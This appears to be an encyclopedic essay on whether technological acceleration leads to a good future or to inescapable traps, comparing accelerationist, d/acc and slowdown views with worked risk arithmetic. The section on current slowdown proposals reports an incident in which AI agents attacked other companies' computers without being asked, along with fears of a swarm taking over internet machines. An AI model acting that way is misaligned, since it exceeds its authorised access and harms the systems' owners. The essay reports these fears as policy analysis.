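# Does accelerating technology lead to a good future or to permanent traps?

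## The question and the terms it needs

The debate over accelerating technology is about whether faster technical progress improves humanity's long-run future or also raises the chance that civilisation ends up in a bad state that nobody can leave. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, gave the question its best-known recent form at the end of his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wrote that people need to build and accelerate, but asked, "what is the thing that we are accelerating towards?" He thought the choices made in the twenty-first century might settle humanity's fate for millennia. The philosopher Derek Parfit had earlier called such a period the "hinge of history". In Buterin's view, people would then either fall into one of a number of inescapable traps or find a way to a future in which they keep their freedom and agency.

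Two events prompted the essay. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which praised technology and markets as leading to a much brighter future and attacked what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. Fortune (2023) described Buterin's 10,000-word essay as a response to it. Then in November the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. This set off a public argument over whether the company was moving too fast towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. Buterin thought that delaying technology by even a decade would be very harmful, but also that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and he did not fully side with either camp.

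Buterin illustrated his position with three drawings based on an internet meme of a boy on a forking road, and explained them the next year on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The accelerationist drawing has one road, which leads to a bright castle. A bear is chasing the boy and will eat him if he dawdles. In the anti-technology drawing there is no bear, the bright castle is beside or behind the boy, and the road ahead leads only to a dark castle under a thunderstorm. Buterin's own drawing has both the bear and the fork, so standing still is fatal and one of the two roads ahead is bad.

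The drawing is a useful start, but it simplifies the choice by showing a single fork. The closing question mentions several traps, and technological development involves a long series of choices, some of which people can reverse. The most important question about the dark castle is whether people can leave it.

### Trajectories, catastrophes and lock-in

The **long-run trajectory** of civilisation is how well things go over its whole future, pictured as a curve of value over time. The philosopher Toby Ord formalises this idea in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. The height of the curve at any moment is the value of humanity at that moment. For a classical utilitarian, this is total happiness minus total suffering; other theories can also count knowledge, art or equality. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, or its average height times its duration. Ord notes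 that a typical species lasts about a million years, so most species in humanity's position could expect some 10,000 more centuries. If the average future century were only as good as the present one, that future would be worth 10,000 times as much as this century.

The method works only if value can be added up and assigned to dates, which rules out some views in population ethics, such as ranking futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Ord also grants that if personal freedoms matter for reasons unconnected with value, the curve leaves them out. That limit matters for Buterin's view, because he judges a future by its freedom and agency. In the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's novels, people live for centuries in comfort while superintelligent machines make every serious decision. Buterin regards the humans there as pets and thinks their condition would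 be very hard to escape. A utilitarian who measured only happiness might draw the Culture's curve very high, and so might disagree with Buterin about whether it is a trap even if they agreed on every fact about it.

**Acceleration** means making technological development happen sooner or faster than it otherwise would. Ord separates two versions. In an "advancement", humanity reaches every later stage earlier by a fixed amount, say one year. In a "speed-up", humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so the gain in time keeps growing. Speed-ups are probably rarer, because making a breakthrough that someone would eventually have made only brings its date forward. Ord thinks this was true of agriculture, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world; the phonetic alphabet, which arose once, is a better candidate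 for a speed-up.

Neither version is good by definition. If humanity advances by one year and its history ends on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, it trades a year at today's level for an extra year at the final level. That is a gain if things have improved by then. But if a dangerous invention ends humanity's history, and that invention also arrives a year early, humanity loses a year and gains nothing in return.

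An **existential catastrophe** is human extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Humanity could survive under a permanent worldwide tyranny, but its future might have little value or be worse than no future at all, in which case a longer one would do more harm. Buterin fears both extinction and tyranny. He thinks parts of civilisation would survive a nuclear war or an artificial pandemic and could rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. He also worries about AI surveillance. Distance and the limits on how many people a regime can watch have always left its opponents somewhere to regroup, and AI surveillance could permanently remove the last of those places.

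Both outcomes are **traps**: bad states that are impossible, or almost impossible, to leave. Considering them together is useful because a measure against one may lead to the other. Buterin argues, for example, that a licensing scheme confining advanced AI to a few organisations might lower the risk of extinction but raise the chance of permanent centralised totalitarianism.

**Lock-in** is a wider and more neutral term. It means that some feature of the world, good or bad, becomes very likely to persist for an extremely long time. Permanent slavery and a permanent end to slavery would both be lock-ins. Good lock-in is difficult because the generation that brings it about has to judge its own values, and most past generations would have locked in something that people now find appalling. People also disagree about how far lock-in is possible. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the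 most important century for humanity, but he counted lock-in among the weakest parts of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

An **open path** is a course of development on which people can still notice mistakes and change direction. Buterin is optimistic largely because people have made such corrections before. London had its Great Smog in 1952 and has far cleaner air today, and the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. He writes that one version of civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, provided that people make the effort. These cases are good evidence that societies can repair slow and visible damage. They are much weaker evidence that societies can avoid traps, because the repairs came years after the damage began,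 and a trap is a mistake that can't be fixed later.

A society could stay on an open path through centuries of misrule. Keeping the path open may even require some lock-in, such as a durable rule that nobody may silence critics or seize unlimited power.

### How a trap differs from a long bad period

Some simple arithmetic makes the definition of a trap exact. The percentages that follow are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

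Take a bad state, say a world dictatorship, with a 1% chance of ending in any given century. On average it lasts 1 divided by 0.01, or 100 centuries. That is 10,000 years, longer than all of recorded history, and to anyone living under the dictatorship it would look eternal. Yet it does end. Half of all such states would be over within 69 centuries, and in a future of 10,000 centuries the average one would take up about 1% of the time. A true trap, with no chance of exit, takes up all the time that remains. (The exit also has to lead somewhere better. A tyranny that ends in extinction has exchanged one trap for another.)

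Whether a chance of exit counts as "negligible" under the definition depends on how long the future lasts. Suppose the chance is one in a million per century. Over 10,000 centuries, the chance of exit is about 1%, so the state is effectively a trap for a species with an ordinary lifespan. Over a billion years, or ten million centuries, the same state would almost certainly end.

The chance of falling into a trap works the same way. If each century carries a 1% risk, the chance of still being free after 100 centuries is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. Cutting the risk to 0.1% per century only delays this, so that the chance falls to about 37% after 1,000 centuries. The result is different if the risk keeps shrinking.

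| Risk of entering a trap | Still free after 10 centuries | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% in every century | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% in every century | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% in the first century, then halving each century | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

An open path can therefore stay open indefinitely only if the danger in each year falls towards zero. A risk of 1% per century is only about one in 10,000 per year, which most people would ignore in their own lives, but if it never falls, it makes a trap almost certain over a long enough future. The danger must also fall fast enough that the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite sum. If the risk were 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, civilisation would still be sure to fall into a trap eventually,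 although the chance of having avoided one after 10,000 centuries would be about 91%. Over any period that people can plan for, the important thing is that the risk declines steadily.

A small risk that persists can eventually do more harm than a large risk faced only once. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9%, down from around 10% the year before. If civilisation faced a 10% risk only once, it would have a 90% chance of an open future. With a constant risk of 1% per century, the cumulative risk would reach 10% in between ten and eleven centuries and keep rising.

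How much of the future goes well depends on the chance of recovering from a bad state as well as the chance of falling into one. Imagine a world that alternates between freedom and tyranny, with a 1% chance per century of losing freedom and a 1% chance per century of regaining it. Over the very long run, it is free half the time. If the chance of recovery rises to 9%, it is free 90% of the time. If recovery is impossible, the long-run share is zero, however small the constant risk of losing freedom. Keeping recovery possible can therefore achieve much of what people usually expect from prevention, but only against dangers that leave someone alive to recover.

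### Speed, direction and destination

Arguments about technology often mix three questions: how fast to go, in which direction, and to what end. Buterin's drawing contains all three. The bear is a reason for speed, the fork is a choice of direction, and the castles are destinations. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that Buterin's essay does not reduce to any one slogan such as "stop", "slow down" or "go faster", all of which concern speed. Someone who wants vaccines sooner and superintelligence later has no single position on speed, because they want the technologies to arrive in a different order.

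The distinction affects what people should work on. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) argues that a standard case for progress depends on whether progress also brings forward the end of humanity, and nobody knows whether it does. One remedy he proposes is to find out more about that link, and the other is to favour some kinds of progress over others, "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there".

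People can also agree on a direction but want different destinations. Two governments might both give priority to better cyber defence, one to protect its citizens' privacy and the other to protect its own surveillance system from them. And an apparent preference about speed may be a preference about who ends up in charge. In nine small online polls, Buterin asked people whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised by a single group with a ten-year lead. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. His followers don't represent the general public, and the polls offered no third option, so the result is weak evidence that people want slower AI in general. It does suggest that many respondents dislike a monopoly more than a delay.

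Buterin's question has four main answers, and a person can hold more than one because they address different parts of it. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want the fastest possible technological progress because they expect enormous benefits and think delay is the greater danger. Advocates of slowing down would hold back the most dangerous technologies, especially superintelligence, until there is good reason to think them safe. Buterin's own programme, d/acc, would accelerate defensive, decentralised and democratic technology first, so that protection arrives before the threats. A fourth group wants people to work out what kind of society they are heading for before they get there, because it doubts that market competition and rivalry between states will lead to a good one by default.

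## The view that faster progress brings a good future

Accelerationists expect technology to keep improving human life, as it has for roughly three centuries, and they want each improvement as early as possible. Andreessen argues for this mostly from economics in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Effective accelerationism dates from May 2022, when someone using the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter (*Tech Strikes Back*, The New Atlantis). He is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs the company Extropic, and he argues from thermodynamics. The economist Tyler Cowen made a more cautious moral case for growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018).

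Andreessen denies that he is a utopian, and he doesn't expect an apocalypse either. He borrows the economist Thomas Sowell's "constrained vision", which means taking people as they are, testing ideas and improving things at the margin. Yet he wants everyone on Earth to use a thousand times as much energy as people in rich countries use now, and he thinks the population could easily reach 50 billion.

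### Compounding growth and the record so far

Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth forever. He also says that "everything good is downstream of growth". That is an exaggeration, but the arithmetic behind his concern with growth is sound.

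If incomes across a society grow by 1% a year, an income of $10,000 becomes about $27,000 after a century. At 2% growth it becomes about $72,000, a level the slower society takes 199 years to reach. By comparison, a single disaster that destroys a tenth of everyone's income sets a society growing at 2% back by just over five years, provided that growth then resumes. A small but lasting cut in the growth rate can therefore cost far more than a recession.

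Cowen builds his ethics on this. He argues that a benefit doesn't matter less because it comes to someone born later, so people today should give great weight to the compounded gains of their descendants. He wants societies to maximise the sustainable rate of growth, within limits set by human rights, and he counts leisure and a good environment as part of wealth. Growth has to be sustainable because gains multiply, and a single collapse to zero wipes out all of them, so Cowen treats the stability of civilisation as a goal alongside growth.

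An extra $1,000 also adds more to a poor person's wellbeing than to a rich person's. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, a century of 2% growth still improves wellbeing about twice as much as a century of 1% growth, although it brings nearly four times the extra income.

The historical record gives accelerationists their best evidence. Historians estimate that worldwide life expectancy was a little over 30 years in 1900, and the United Nations now puts it at about 73. According to the World Bank, the share of people living in extreme poverty has fallen from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth. Buterin accepts this evidence in *My techno-optimism*, noting that both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are visible on a chart of life expectancy, but that the gains from food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. He adds that if biotechnology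 advances as much in the next 75 years as computers did in the last 75, the results may exceed almost everyone's expectations.

This record is strong evidence that new technologies usually help and that people who predicted otherwise were usually wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about rare, irreversible disasters. Suppose that every decade since 1750 had carried a 2% chance of a catastrophe that permanently ended civilisation. The risk would have been about 18% per century, which most people would find alarming, yet the chance of getting through all 27 decades would still have been about 58%. People would therefore probably see a record without such a catastrophe even if the danger had been severe, and if one had happened, nobody would be here to examine the record.

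The historical record may also be a poor guide to AI. Buterin agrees that history favours the optimists if AI is like the printing press, the telephone and the aeroplane. But he thinks AI may be a new type of mind that could overtake humans. Its arrival would then be more like humans surpassing monkeys, which did not go well for the monkeys, and there are few such events to learn from.

### The lives that delay costs

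If a life-saving technology arrives late, some people die whom it would have saved. Andreessen applies this to AI, which he expects to reduce deaths from causes including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. Andreessen also points to the history of nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by 2000, but the country never built most of them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He considers the failure to deploy nuclear power perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made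 in his lifetime. Whatever the cause, coal plants kept polluting the air while people worried about reactors, which shows how caution about one technology can prolong the use of a more harmful one.

But haste can also cause deaths if it raises the risk of human extinction. With roughly eight billion people alive, an increase of one-tenth of a percentage point in that risk means eight million more deaths on average, before counting anyone not yet born. If a year's delay lowered the risk by that much, it would save more lives than were lost to delay in the example above. Whether it would depends on how speed affects risk, which economists have modelled formally. Andreessen doesn't try to answer this question. He lists "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he regards as a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation.

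Andreessen is also wrong to call delay murder. Medical regulators delay every new drug while companies test it, and some patients die waiting for drugs that turn out to work. Few people call the regulators murderers, because untested drugs kill patients too. The better conclusion from his argument is that delay needs a justification, and that anyone who proposes it should count the people who will die in the meantime.

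### Whether the next technology repairs the last

Andreessen claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. He cites the Green Revolution as the answer to starvation and vaccines as the answer to pandemics. He says that rich, inventive societies clean up their environment while stagnant ones do not, and gives the Soviet Union's destruction of the Aral Sea as an example. He also notes that carbon emissions per person in the United States are lower than they were a century ago. But the climate responds to total emissions, and the country now has about three times as many people.

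Buterin adds China to the cases of London and the ozone layer. He saw heavy smog there in 2014, bad enough by one estimate to shorten lives by more than five years, but by 2020 he often found the air as clean as in many Western cities. Buterin thinks people made these improvements on purpose, whereas Andreessen credits the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land for the combination of technology and markets. Andreessen expects this machine to spiral upwards without end.

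The ozone case supports Buterin. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans, and the gases damaged the ozone layer. Shoppers had little reason to pay extra for a safer refrigerator, since one purchase made no visible difference to the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase the gases out. Buterin argues that solar power similarly became cheap because decades of public concern about the climate led engineers to work on it and companies and governments to pay for research. Andreessen is right that fixing these problems required inventions, since the treaty would have been much harder to keep without substitute chemicals, but invention alone would not have been enough.

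Verdon has a different objection to worrying about harms in advance. In a 2026 interview on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he said that people who dwell on a disaster make it more likely, which he calls "hyperstition". For instance, researchers who fear a terrible virus may start exploring dangerous designs and then let one escape from the laboratory. This is a fair warning about some kinds of safety research, but it fails as a general rule. Governments acted to protect the ozone layer only after chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy it.

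Repairing harm also takes time. Climate change is Buterin's main exception to the trend of improvement. Solar power and batteries are now improving quickly, but he cites studies suggesting that climate change could still cause a hundred million excess deaths by the end of the century. A late repair still helps when most people survive to benefit from it, but critics of the accelerationists point out that it comes too late if the first serious error is a trap.

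An accelerationist can answer that errors usually start small. If each generation of AI is only a little more capable than the last, people will meet small failures before large ones, and they can use older, better-understood systems to contain newer ones. Harm from AI would then build up gradually, like smog, rather than cause sudden extinction. This argument assumes that progress will be gradual and that people will take early failures seriously enough to stop and fix them. The second assumption is in tension with accelerationists' own view that most reasons for stopping are bad.

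### Markets, planners and variety

The case for markets starts with the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that a central planner can't collect all the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people who each know about their own work, needs and surroundings. Prices remove much of the need to collect it. When copper becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and people everywhere use less of it without having to know why. This is why Andreessen calls the market a "discovery machine". He thinks nobody needs to specify a good future in advance, because buyers and sellers will find better arrangements than any planner could have listed.

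He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create. The other 98% goes to everybody else, so he calls innovation philanthropic by a ratio of about 50 to 1. The estimate is a good reply to the complaint that technology only enriches its owners, but it covers only how the gains are shared, not how large the harms to bystanders are.

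Verdon gives this argument a biological form. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of the movement's founding posts from 2022, he appeals to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half of all firms stay the same size each year and half grow by 20%. Average growth is 10% in the first year, but the faster firms then make up more of the total, so the next year's average is about 10.9%. If the faster half grows by 40% instead, the average rises from 20% to about 23.3%, an increase nearly four times as large. Verdon concludes that regulators who suppress variety slow down adaptation, and that their simple models of a chaotic society would mislead them even if they could observe everything.

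This is a strong argument for letting people experiment, but it has two limits. First, "fitness" in the theorem means success at multiplying. Useful medicines spread, but so do computer viruses and addictive products, so selection favours good outcomes only where the things that spread are also good for people. Second, the argument holds only if the other experimenters survive a failure. Verdon compares a free market to many walkers exploring a landscape, which works only as long as one walker's fall doesn't kill the rest. Markets can tolerate thousands of bankruptcies because other firms survive and can learn from them, whereas an experiment that could destroy all the experimenters might leave no one to learn from it.

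### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon's most distinctive argument in the *Notes* is that physics itself favours acceleration. The argument uses the concepts of free energy and entropy. Free energy is energy available to do work, such as the energy in sunlight or fuel, and entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless.

1. Matter that receives a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself in ways that help it to absorb more energy and persist. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
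2. The universe therefore makes futures exponentially more likely when the matter in them captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
3. Living things do this well, and copies of them do it faster, so evolution is a special case of the principle.
4. Intelligence helps living things to find resources, so the principle favours intelligence too.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people. Capitalism directs resources to the useful ones, which makes it a form of intelligence that serves civilisation's growth.
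6. People should help this process along and follow the "will of the universe". Its end point is the "technocapital singularity", a civilisation that captures energy on an ever larger scale.

The argument's first weak point is its second step, which Verdon derives from a fluctuation theorem. This theorem compares the chance that a microscopic process happens with the chance that it happens in reverse. If a process produces an amount of entropy *s*, in suitable units, it is *e* to the power *s* times as likely to run forwards as backwards. For *s* = 10 that is about 22,000 times, which is why nobody sees smoke turn back into wood. But the theorem doesn't show which of two different processes is more likely, because that also depends on how quickly each can start. Coal, for example, holds a lot of free energy but can lie underground for 300 million years without burning. Human history proves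 that intelligent civilisations that use a lot of energy are possible, but the theorem doesn't show that they are the likely outcome.

Even if the first five steps are true, the sixth doesn't follow, because a fact about where things tend to go is not a reason to want them to go there. Physics also makes it very likely that everyone will eventually die, but that is no reason for doctors to let patients die. Verdon said in the interview that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress", in which case progress hardly needs a movement to defend it. But if people can stop it, they need a reason not to, and that reason has to come from somewhere other than physics.

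When critics ask Verdon about suffering, he replies that it is not an objective quantity in physics and that the capture of free energy is a better measure of civilisation's progress. Taken literally, this measure would rank the Sun far above humanity, because the Sun turns free energy into entropy roughly twenty trillion times as fast. Verdon's more careful version measures how much energy a form of life uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts. That avoids the problem with the Sun, but a world dictatorship that captured enormous amounts of energy and never fell would still score very well. A measure that rewards size and persistence cannot distinguish a good future from a trap, so the argument gives no reason to call its end point good.

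The future Verdon describes may not include humans either. He says e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life, and he expects some minds to merge with machines and others to be wholly synthetic. In his view, humans who stay as they are would gradually become less fit and die out. He also asserts in the *Notes* that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but he gives no evidence for this. If he is wrong, the universe could fill with machines that experience nothing. Andreessen also wants faster progress, but he insists that the techno-capital machine works for humans and that people will remain the masters of technology.

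### Stagnation and central control as traps

Accelerationists think that caution is what leads to the dark castle. Andreessen compares societies to sharks, which must keep moving or die. When an economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, so he expects people to turn on each other until society decays and collapses. Verdon adds that a species that stays the same while its environment changes will lose its place in it. Buterin offers some historical support, noting that fears in the 1970s that growth would exhaust the Earth's resources helped to inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India.

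Stagnation is certainly bad, but it is probably not a trap in the strict sense. Andreessen opens his manifesto with a passage by the writer Marian Tupy, who observes that a Sumerian born in 4000 BC would have found life in England at the Norman Conquest fairly familiar. That period of very slow progress lasted about 5,000 years, but it ended. A modern society that stagnated might be in more danger than the Sumerians were, because it would have nuclear weapons and engineered viruses and would never develop better defences against them. Even then, the weapons or viruses would cause the permanent harm, and stagnation would add to the danger by prolonging exposure to them.

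The worry about central control is stronger. To stop dangerous AI research everywhere, an authority would need to know what people everywhere do with powerful computers, and it could use that knowledge against its opponents. Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability, because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict and dominate them. He wants to spread AI widely, partly through open-source software, and he opposes a merger between governments and AI laboratories. Buterin shares much of this fear. According to the notes to the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a 2026 debate between the two men, d/acc aims to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control.

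It is less clear that maximum speed prevents such a gap. Andreessen believes that markets prevent monopolies, but if a laboratory can use its best AI to build the next one, a small lead may grow before competitors catch up. Spreading AI evenly might require someone to hold the leader back. An accelerationist who most fears concentrated power would then have to decide whether to give up some speed.

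## The view that dangerous technology should be slowed until it is safe

People who want to slow dangerous technology usually accept most of what accelerationists claim about progress. They expect medicine and clean energy to keep improving life. But they worry that a few inventions could end civilisation before anyone learns to handle them, and most want only to delay those inventions, not to stop them permanently.

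### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the "time of perils" argument its name in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He thought every technical civilisation eventually becomes able to destroy itself. Some limit what they allow themselves to do and "safely pass through the time of perils", and the others perish. Humanity is in trouble, in his view, because its power has grown faster than its wisdom.

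Sagan gave asteroid deflection as one example. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. Because large impacts are so rare, he considered misuse of the technology a greater danger than the asteroids, and advised against building it soon.

Ord turned the argument into a plan in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He dates the time of perils from 16 July 1945, when American scientists tested the first atomic bomb. He expects it to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either bring the risks under control or succumb to them. The first goal of his plan is **existential security**, a lasting state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is very low. Humanity would wait until then to settle what it values, in a period he calls the long reflection, and to make choices it can't take back.

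Ord also estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, as he saw it in 2020.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
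| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All causes** | **1 in 6** |

These numbers are Ord's own judgement. He thought any of them could easily be three times too high or too low, and he had already allowed for people making a serious effort to reduce the risks. The estimate for natural risks has the best support, because humans have survived them for about 2,000 centuries. There is no such record for AI, the largest risk in his estimates. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He described changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. His figure for AI is not unusual. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers, on average, put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10%.

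If humanity faced a one-in-six risk every century, it would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. If it faced that risk in only one century and only natural risks afterwards, the chance would be about 83%. The case for great caution now therefore depends on the danger falling later, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reason to expect it to fall that much.

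Even if we are living in a time of perils, that alone would not justify slowing technology. Sagan and Ord describe a gap between power and wisdom, which people can close by gaining wisdom faster or by gaining power more slowly. A slowdown that also stopped safety research would leave the gap as wide as before.

### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more exact reason for restraint in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are helpful inventions, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom attributes this more to luck than to care, and nobody knows how to undo an invention.

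His main example is the atomic bomb, which needs enriched uranium or plutonium that only large organisations can produce. Physicists could not have been sure of that before they did the research. Suppose anyone could have made a bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use it, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 bombers, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

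Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will eventually acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which roughly describes the world today, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and no world authority can reliably prevent states from harming everyone. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

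Bostrom considers four remedies: holding back technology, changing people's motives, policing far more strictly, and governing the world far more effectively. He thinks the first two can help but are unlikely to be enough, since a single failure anywhere could release the technology. To illustrate the third, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags people who behave suspiciously, and officers watch them. He estimates it would cost roughly 1% of the world's economic output. He offers this as a thought experiment and acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant.

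Global surveillance is a severe danger, because a system able to find one bomb-maker in a million could also find everyone who organises a protest. Bostrom counts as devastation any event that kills at least 15% of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could probably recover from one such disaster, but it might never recover from a global police state. Surveillance could therefore replace a survivable disaster with a permanent trap. Bostrom can reply that the survivors would still know how to make the bomb, so the disasters would recur until nobody could rebuild.

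The nine polls Buterin describes in *My techno-optimism* are relevant to the fear of concentrated control. Respondents chose between delaying advanced AI by ten years and letting one group monopolize it. Delay won every time, across three platforms and three candidates for the monopolist, which surprised him. But respondents didn't have to choose who would enforce the delay, and a worldwide ten-year ban might need an enforcer as powerful as the monopolist they had rejected.

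### What advocates of slowing ask for now

Nearly all current proposals are about AI, and the strictest would ban superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress has passed comprehensive regulations. A later Congress could still repeal the ban.

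The more than 1,200 AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for much less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. They did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that the companies may soon automate AI research, that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. An early copy of the list, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and 330 from OpenAI. The signatories are not a neutral sample, but they know the technology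 well and many would lose money if it stalled, which makes their alarm more credible.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went from asking for tools to asking for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computers of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. His plan has three steps:

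1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

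In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the second step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed letting regulators block dangerous models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could forbid a company from training or using a model that passed some threshold of capability without matching improvements in safety. He did not specify the thresholds. He also proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.

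Such a waiting period slows AI development most when self-improvement is fastest, which is the case Amodei most fears. Suppose that a company needs 120 days to build each generation of AI with the help of the last, and that a 90-day wait adds to this time. In 840 days it would build four generations instead of seven. If AI became so good at research that each generation took only ten days to build, the company would build eight generations instead of 84. The rule would achieve much less if researchers could make the same progress during the wait by using an older model.

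Advocates of stronger measures doubt that this is enough. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating far beyond its present rate. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a particular model will become, so regulators might approve dangerous work. This second objection is more serious because it applies to every proposal that lets development continue once a model has passed a test. A ban that lasts until scientists agree AI is safe has a similar problem, since the scientists also need some way to tell.

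### Earlier cases of restraint

History only partly supports the claim, often made by accelerationists, that nobody can stop a useful technology. In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many countries then banned the cloning of people. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that anyone has cloned a human. The rules on editing human embryos failed at least once, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and other scientists did not rush to copy him.

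Weapons treaties have had mixed results, and much has depended on inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, although Syria had used chemical weapons during its civil war. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. Enriching uranium takes large plants and special equipment, which other governments have a fair chance of noticing.

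Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, collected many cases of people pursuing a technology much more slowly than they could have in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and experiments on cooling the climate. She also describes how US regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about half a million people a year. These examples show that societies don't always build whatever brings money or power. But they don't show that restraint is wise, since the strep A rule may have led to many deaths.

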